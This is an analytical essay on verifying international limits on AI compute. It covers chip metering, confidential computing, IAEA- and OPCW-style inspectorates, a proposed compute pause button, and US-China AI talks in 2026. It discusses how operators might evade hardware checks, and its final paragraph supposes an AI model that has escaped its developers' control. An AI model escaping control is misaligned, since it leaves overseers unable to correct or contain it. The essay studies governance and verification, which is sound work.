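In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's main report on the subject, *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. The five-year figure is their estimate and does not come from a trial. They assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and that the rules will also cover secret military work. Their plan would install special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and build a separate data centre that both sides had checked, where inspectors could run confidential tests.

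It is unclear whether anyone is making an effort on that scale. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a one-day meeting in May 2026 on ways to produce trustworthy evidence about AI systems, including recomputation, sensors and cryptographic proofs. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended, which suggests a growing field but not yet a major government programme.

Ansari is less hopeful about the timing. He rates 20 hardware mechanisms as deployable now, near-term, in need of research, or speculative. Cloud companies' billing records count as deployable now because the companies already collect them. But he concludes that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proofs of training, are the least mature.

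Meters are harder to secure than to fit on a chip. One proposal would place 10,000 small security blocks on each chip, using at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100. The H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, but they are meant for debugging, and an owner might be able to interfere with them through the chip's software. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. After those five and a half to eight years, chip production may have spread to more companies and countries and become harder to control.

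Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell chips already support confidential computing, which protects data during processing and can provide evidence of what software a chip is running. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers this usable on a limited scale for less sensitive work, but thinks governments would need to invest heavily in more secure data centres for the most sensitive work.

In a working draft, *A System Overview for Near Term Low Trust AI Compute*, Cankaya argues against waiting for new chips. He proposes adding network taps and other monitors to existing data centres within weeks or months, ideally for less than 1% of the cost of the hardware they monitor. He argues that rival governments would struggle to trust a new security chip because nobody has found a way to prove that an advanced chip contains no hidden flaw. A government that wanted to stay in the agreement would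 have to avoid detection every time it cheated, so occasional random checks might be enough to deter it.

One reader of the draft argued that making every training run exactly repeatable would mean re-engineering all the software, and that the expense would drive both honest and dishonest operators towards unmonitored hardware. Another worried that frequent false alarms would let a cheat dismiss a real detection as one more error. Cankaya had shown that inference was repeatable, which the first critic accepted. For training, he suggested starting with inference checks and auditing finished models until better methods were ready, but someone could copy a model before it was audited.

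These time estimates are for different things, so they conflict less than they appear to. Cankaya's weeks or months are a target for installing equipment that engineers have not finished designing. The five years in the Oxford report cover a whole system that could withstand a hostile government, and Ansari's longer estimate includes replacing many of the chips already in use. Existing hardware is probably good enough to verify inference by cooperative operators fairly soon, but nobody has yet shown that it can verify frontier training by an operator determined to cheat.

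Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could control known sites even if the better methods are never developed. If the inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, they would have the operator switch the chips off and then check that they stayed off. Confirming that a machine has no power is much easier than confirming what it is calculating. But Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, not the commercial and political consequences, which would be severe for a data centre that also serves millions of ordinary customers.

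## Proposals for an AI inspectorate, 2023–2026

The IAEA inspects nuclear plants under agreements with the countries that host them. AI inspectors would also need a government's permission before they could count a data centre's chips or watch an operator switch them off. Since 2023 several people have called for an agency like the IAEA for AI. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The agency would inspect and require audits of systems above some threshold of capability or computing power. In June the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create it.

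### What countries gained from accepting inspectors

Countries accepted the IAEA's inspectors partly because they wanted nuclear power. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an international agency that would make nuclear material available for civilian use, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty later built on this idea. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted safeguards. In return, the treaty recognised their right to nuclear energy and promised them access to equipment, materials and scientific information.

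This bargain was easier to enforce because there were few suppliers. The treaty forbids its members to export nuclear material or specialised equipment to countries without nuclear weapons unless safeguards apply. The main suppliers began meeting in 1975 to coordinate their rules. There were only seven of them, including the Soviet Union, so a government that wanted a reactor without inspections had few places to buy one.

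The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries that already had the bomb keep their nuclear weapons, and the IAEA does not count those weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union limited theirs through separate agreements, which each accepted because it wanted limits on the other.

An AI agency could offer most governments a similar bargain, with chips in place of reactors. The United Nations advisory brief on verification suggests that governments could reserve large-scale compute for certified developers from participating countries. It also expresses hope that verification would help spread AI's benefits more evenly. Nearly every country imports its AI chips, and the brief estimates that TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, so the suppliers would have considerable leverage. The American AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 would have used some of this leverage, but for the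 US government's purposes and without an international agency.

But the offer would mean much less to the United States, which controls much of the supply, or to China, which is developing its own chips, and these are the two countries whose compliance matters most. An agency modelled on the IAEA might therefore work well for countries that buy AI chips but might do little to restrain the two leaders, which would need an arrangement closer to the missile agreements.

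### Private companies and civilian customers

The IAEA makes its agreements with states, which are then responsible for the companies on their territory. The fact that private companies develop most of the leading AI models need not rule out an inspectorate. Private utilities own many of the nuclear plants that the IAEA inspects, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has verified the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997, routinely inspects commercial chemical plants.

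The greater problem is that an AI company can move its work abroad much more easily than a utility can move a reactor. According to the United Nations brief, a developer could avoid checks tied to one location by renting data-centre capacity in another country. To prevent this, a treaty would have to make governments responsible for what their companies do abroad, or include nearly every country with large data centres.

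Civilian demand also makes inspections more intrusive. A cloud company's data centre may be working for banks, hospitals and an army at the same moment, and an inspector might see secrets belonging to any of them. This fits Vaynman and Volpe's idea of integration, that an inspection reveals more when a technology has more uses. A nuclear reactor, by contrast, mostly does one job, and its operator regularly shuts it down to refuel. The number of sites is not the obstacle, since the estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts are comparable with the 400 or so nuclear power reactors in operation.

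### From advance notice to a pause button

The United Nations brief describes a fairly modest reporting system. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the compute provider would check for that notice before giving the developer access. The system would at first cover only large training runs and could later grow into a licensing scheme.

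This is practical where one company rents chips from another, because the supplier has its own records. It is much weaker for a company like Google, which trains models in its own data centres and would be checking itself. An outside inspector would still have to confirm that Google had reported all its large training runs.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a much more ambitious system. Most of them are independent researchers, and one works for PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI. They want a "Compute Pause Button" that would let governments stop all training runs above an agreed size. Their plan, which draws mainly on research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation, combines three kinds of control:

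- *Controls in the hardware*: chips would limit how much training they could do, need a renewable licence to keep working, or connect at high speed only to an approved set of other chips.
- *Tracing*: a global registry would follow chips and key components from the factory onwards, and sellers would have to establish who their customers were.
- *Legal limits*: governments would restrict exports and set quotas for chip production.

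Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the system to income tax, where a law defines what people owe, employers deduct it from wages, and auditors later check the accounts. Similarly, a treaty would set the limit, the hardware would block most violations, and inspectors would look for the rest. Each would be weak alone, since inspectors cannot identify a violation without a rule, and cheating is more likely when nobody checks.

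Earlier proposals have set limits of 10²⁰ FLOP/s on the speed of a cluster and 10²⁵ FLOP on the size of a training run. These limits would need different checks. A cluster at the first limit would have about 100,000 H100s, which inspectors could count. At 40% of peak speed, this permitted cluster could reach the second limit in about three days and exceed it if it kept running. Inspectors could detect that only by checking what the cluster had computed.

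Al Ramiah and colleagues would have a panel of experts revise the limit regularly, because better algorithms make any fixed limit less useful. The panel would lower it when a model reached a given standard with less compute than earlier models had needed. In the 1990s, American officials had to keep raising their speed limits for computers. Repeatedly lowering a limit would probably be harder, since each revision would make more existing data centres subject to inspection.

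The proposal takes the IAEA, the OPCW and the Wassenaar Arrangement as models. The OPCW is probably the most useful model for a technology with many civilian customers. Wassenaar is a poor model for a pause because its members cannot veto one another's sales. OPCW members have a legal right to demand a "challenge inspection" of any suspicious site, but none used it in the organisation's first 25 years. Al Ramiah and colleagues do not claim that the political will or the technology for their plan exists yet.

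*AI needs trust*, a September 2026 article from the Lowy Institute, argues that inspectors should come from countries with no leading AI companies. An American or Chinese inspector might favour companies at home or use a visit to copy a rival's methods, whereas Australia would have less to gain from either. The article suggests joint research by Australia's nuclear safeguards office and its AI Safety Institute, and voluntary trials of monitoring equipment in the country's 160 data centres. It accepts that China would not see Australia, an American ally, as neutral.

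The article's main precedent is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which Australia rescued by taking the text to the UN General Assembly after one country blocked it. Australia now hosts 21 of the treaty's monitoring stations. The precedent is only partly encouraging, because a middle-sized country can help build a monitoring network but can't make the great powers accept inspectors. The treaty has never come into force, so its provisions for on-site inspection remain unavailable.

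### Dialogue without inspection

In 2026 limits on AI became a subject of high-level diplomacy, but almost none of the results included verification. Altman briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September, and a public appeal, *Pacing the Frontier*, called for restraint, but neither gave anyone a right to inspect a data centre. The Lowy Institute article, which refers to the appeal, argues that companies and countries will find it hard to slow down alone despite such calls.

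The United States and China had just held their first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it, according to Taiwan's United Daily News (2026). Officials from the two countries had already held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. On 24 September, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, President Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes the statement.

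The next day the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", and a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical apart from the name of the technology. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes. Neither government has explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November,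 but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the more general Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for cooperation on AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

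VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. The two governments have not publicly defined a major operation or explained how either would check the other's compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Checking would be extremely difficult because an observer who sees an officer approve a strike can't tell whether the officer made a judgment or just accepted the software's recommendation.

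United Daily News reported that the next session of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, but it is unclear whether it went ahead. On 24 November, Abiri (2026) proposed in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Relations had become more difficult because the new American rule on remote access to chips took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, and China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed it.

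The White House accord of 29 September is the only one of these initiatives with an outside check. According to the Associated Press, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it, and it covers internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. The accord is voluntary, and even a strict auditor would give China little assurance because the agreement is between the American government and American companies. VOA also quotes Trump as saying that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which would presumably include an international inspectorate.

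### The case for qualified optimism

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* offers a more hopeful view. Baker wrote it in 2023, when there was no official dialogue of this kind to build on. He asks what obstacles an AI treaty would face if it relied on checks built into chips, and whether nuclear negotiators overcame anything as difficult. He finds a precedent for each of the main obstacles, provided that governments prepare:

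| Obstacle | Nuclear precedent | Preparation needed for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors might expose secrets | Nearly all states disclosed their nuclear energy sites, and the superpowers disclosed their missile bases | Secure ways to check chips without revealing data or code |
| Checks cost money and interrupt work | States accepted similar or higher inspection costs for nuclear plants | Affordable hardware checks, with rules limited to large-scale development |
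| Governments lack legal powers and experience | Every strong nuclear system followed a weaker one | A limited first system that governments can quickly expand |

Baker's cost estimate is rough and assumes that developers could not get round the rules by using ordinary chips that the rules don't cover. He also thinks governments are less willing to pay for AI verification than for nuclear verification because they give AI security a lower priority, though this could change as the risks become more pressing.

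The third precedent is the most useful because it gives governments a reason to start with modest measures. Advance notice of large training runs, for example, would be worth having even if the first version of the scheme missed some of them. But the nuclear system took forty years to get from the IAEA's Statute to the model Additional Protocol, and the main reform came only after Iraq had come close to building a bomb despite inspections. With AI, governments may have less time to learn from failure, because nobody can recover every copy of a dangerous model.

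Baker calls an obstacle manageable if some nuclear verification system faced one at least as difficult and still succeeded. This test treats each obstacle separately, and its precedents come from different agreements, so they do not show that any one system dealt with all the obstacles together. An AI treaty would have to protect commercial secrets, as safeguards do, while also reassuring two military rivals, as the missile treaties did.

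### When better inspection reveals more

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) why such treaties often fail. A country has to open itself enough to convince its rival that it is complying, but what the rival learns may help it in a later crisis or war. Agreement is possible only if:

*Access the verifier needs ≤ access the host can safely allow*

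Two governments may both want a limit and still fail to agree on one if inspectors need more access to verify it than one of them can safely give. For example, Khrushchev feared in 1963 that inspectors would discover Soviet weakness, and Iran has feared that inspectors' reports would guide bombers. Vaynman's later work with Volpe on dual-use technology starts from the same trade-off between transparency and security.

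Daley argues that AI makes this trade-off harder because an improvement in one part of verification can worsen another. He considers a hypothetical US-China agreement that would ban any training run above a certain size unless the developer declared it in advance and accepted monitoring. Companies would keep records that are hard to alter, and a jointly run secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong.

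The Lowy Institute article cites early evidence that a data centre's electricity readings can help to distinguish training from other work. If the secretariat received only these readings, better analysis would therefore reduce the access that inspectors need. But a rival with the same readings could use the same analysis to work out how often the host trained large models and for how long. The host might then insist on less detailed readings, which would restore some of the uncertainty. Daley adds that domestic opponents of the agreement could use any remaining uncertainty to demand still more intrusive checks.

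He identifies a real risk, but his argument doesn't show that verification must become harder overall. That depends on whether better analysis helps inspectors more than it helps spies, which nobody has measured. In the nuclear case, better satellites and seismology often let governments verify with less access. The result for AI will depend largely on who sees the raw measurements.

### Revealing less

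Several options in the United Nations brief would keep raw measurements from inspectors. With confidential computing, a developer could supply its model and an evaluator its tests. Both would review the program that combined them, but each would see only the final result. The brief cautions that some governments could probably break this protection. Metering power use and communication between chips would expose even less, but it could not distinguish permitted training from forbidden training.

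Rival governments could also build and guard a neutral data centre together, much like the jointly checked one that Harack and colleagues propose. Each could examine the equipment before it was installed, which would ease the fear of hidden flaws in the other's chips. A government might still be reluctant to run its most secret military work in a building its rival had helped build, and governments could not use the centre to check work done elsewhere.

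Scientists disagree about how soon stronger hardware checks could be ready for rival governments to use with each other. The United Nations brief reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Baker's first preparation is therefore still a research project, and governments could not base a treaty on it in 2026.

A less demanding option is a warning agreement, under which each side would tell the other about large training runs but could still carry them out. A nuclear precedent is the 1988 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to announce launches of long-range ballistic missiles at least 24 hours ahead. Both sides could check these notices fairly easily because they had satellites that could detect the flash of a launch. A training run produces no such flash, so a warning agreement for AI would need another way to find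 undeclared runs. But a government that failed to detect one would lose less than it would under a cap, because its own projects could continue.

### Whether the leader would agree

Daley thinks even an agreement limited to warnings is possible only if both sides expect development to continue and neither believes that a small, temporary lead will bring a lasting monopoly. The burden of an emergency effort to catch up after a surprise must also outweigh the value of secrecy. If a large lead in AI would give a country a permanent and decisive advantage, the country behind might welcome monitoring, but the leader would have no reason to accept it. He points out that some nuclear agreements rested on rough equality, with each superpower accepting that the other could destroy it, but a race that one country can win outright would lack that equality.

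American statements in 2026 suggest that the United States expects to stay ahead in AI. The Straits Times reports that Trump was reluctant to add safeguards because he wanted to preserve American leadership. According to AsiaOne, Bessent told CNBC that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models and that China's own chips were probably many years behind. These remarks are only indirect evidence of how Washington would respond to a serious Chinese offer, but they make it seem less likely that the United States would propose inspections first.

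But a lead of a few years in chips does not guarantee a permanent lead in AI, and nobody knows whether such a monopoly is possible. The incident channel also suggests that both governments think some dangers do not depend on who is ahead. An American official would want to hear about a Chinese model that had escaped its developers' control, however large the American lead was. That official would have to rely on China to report it under the arrangement announced in September.
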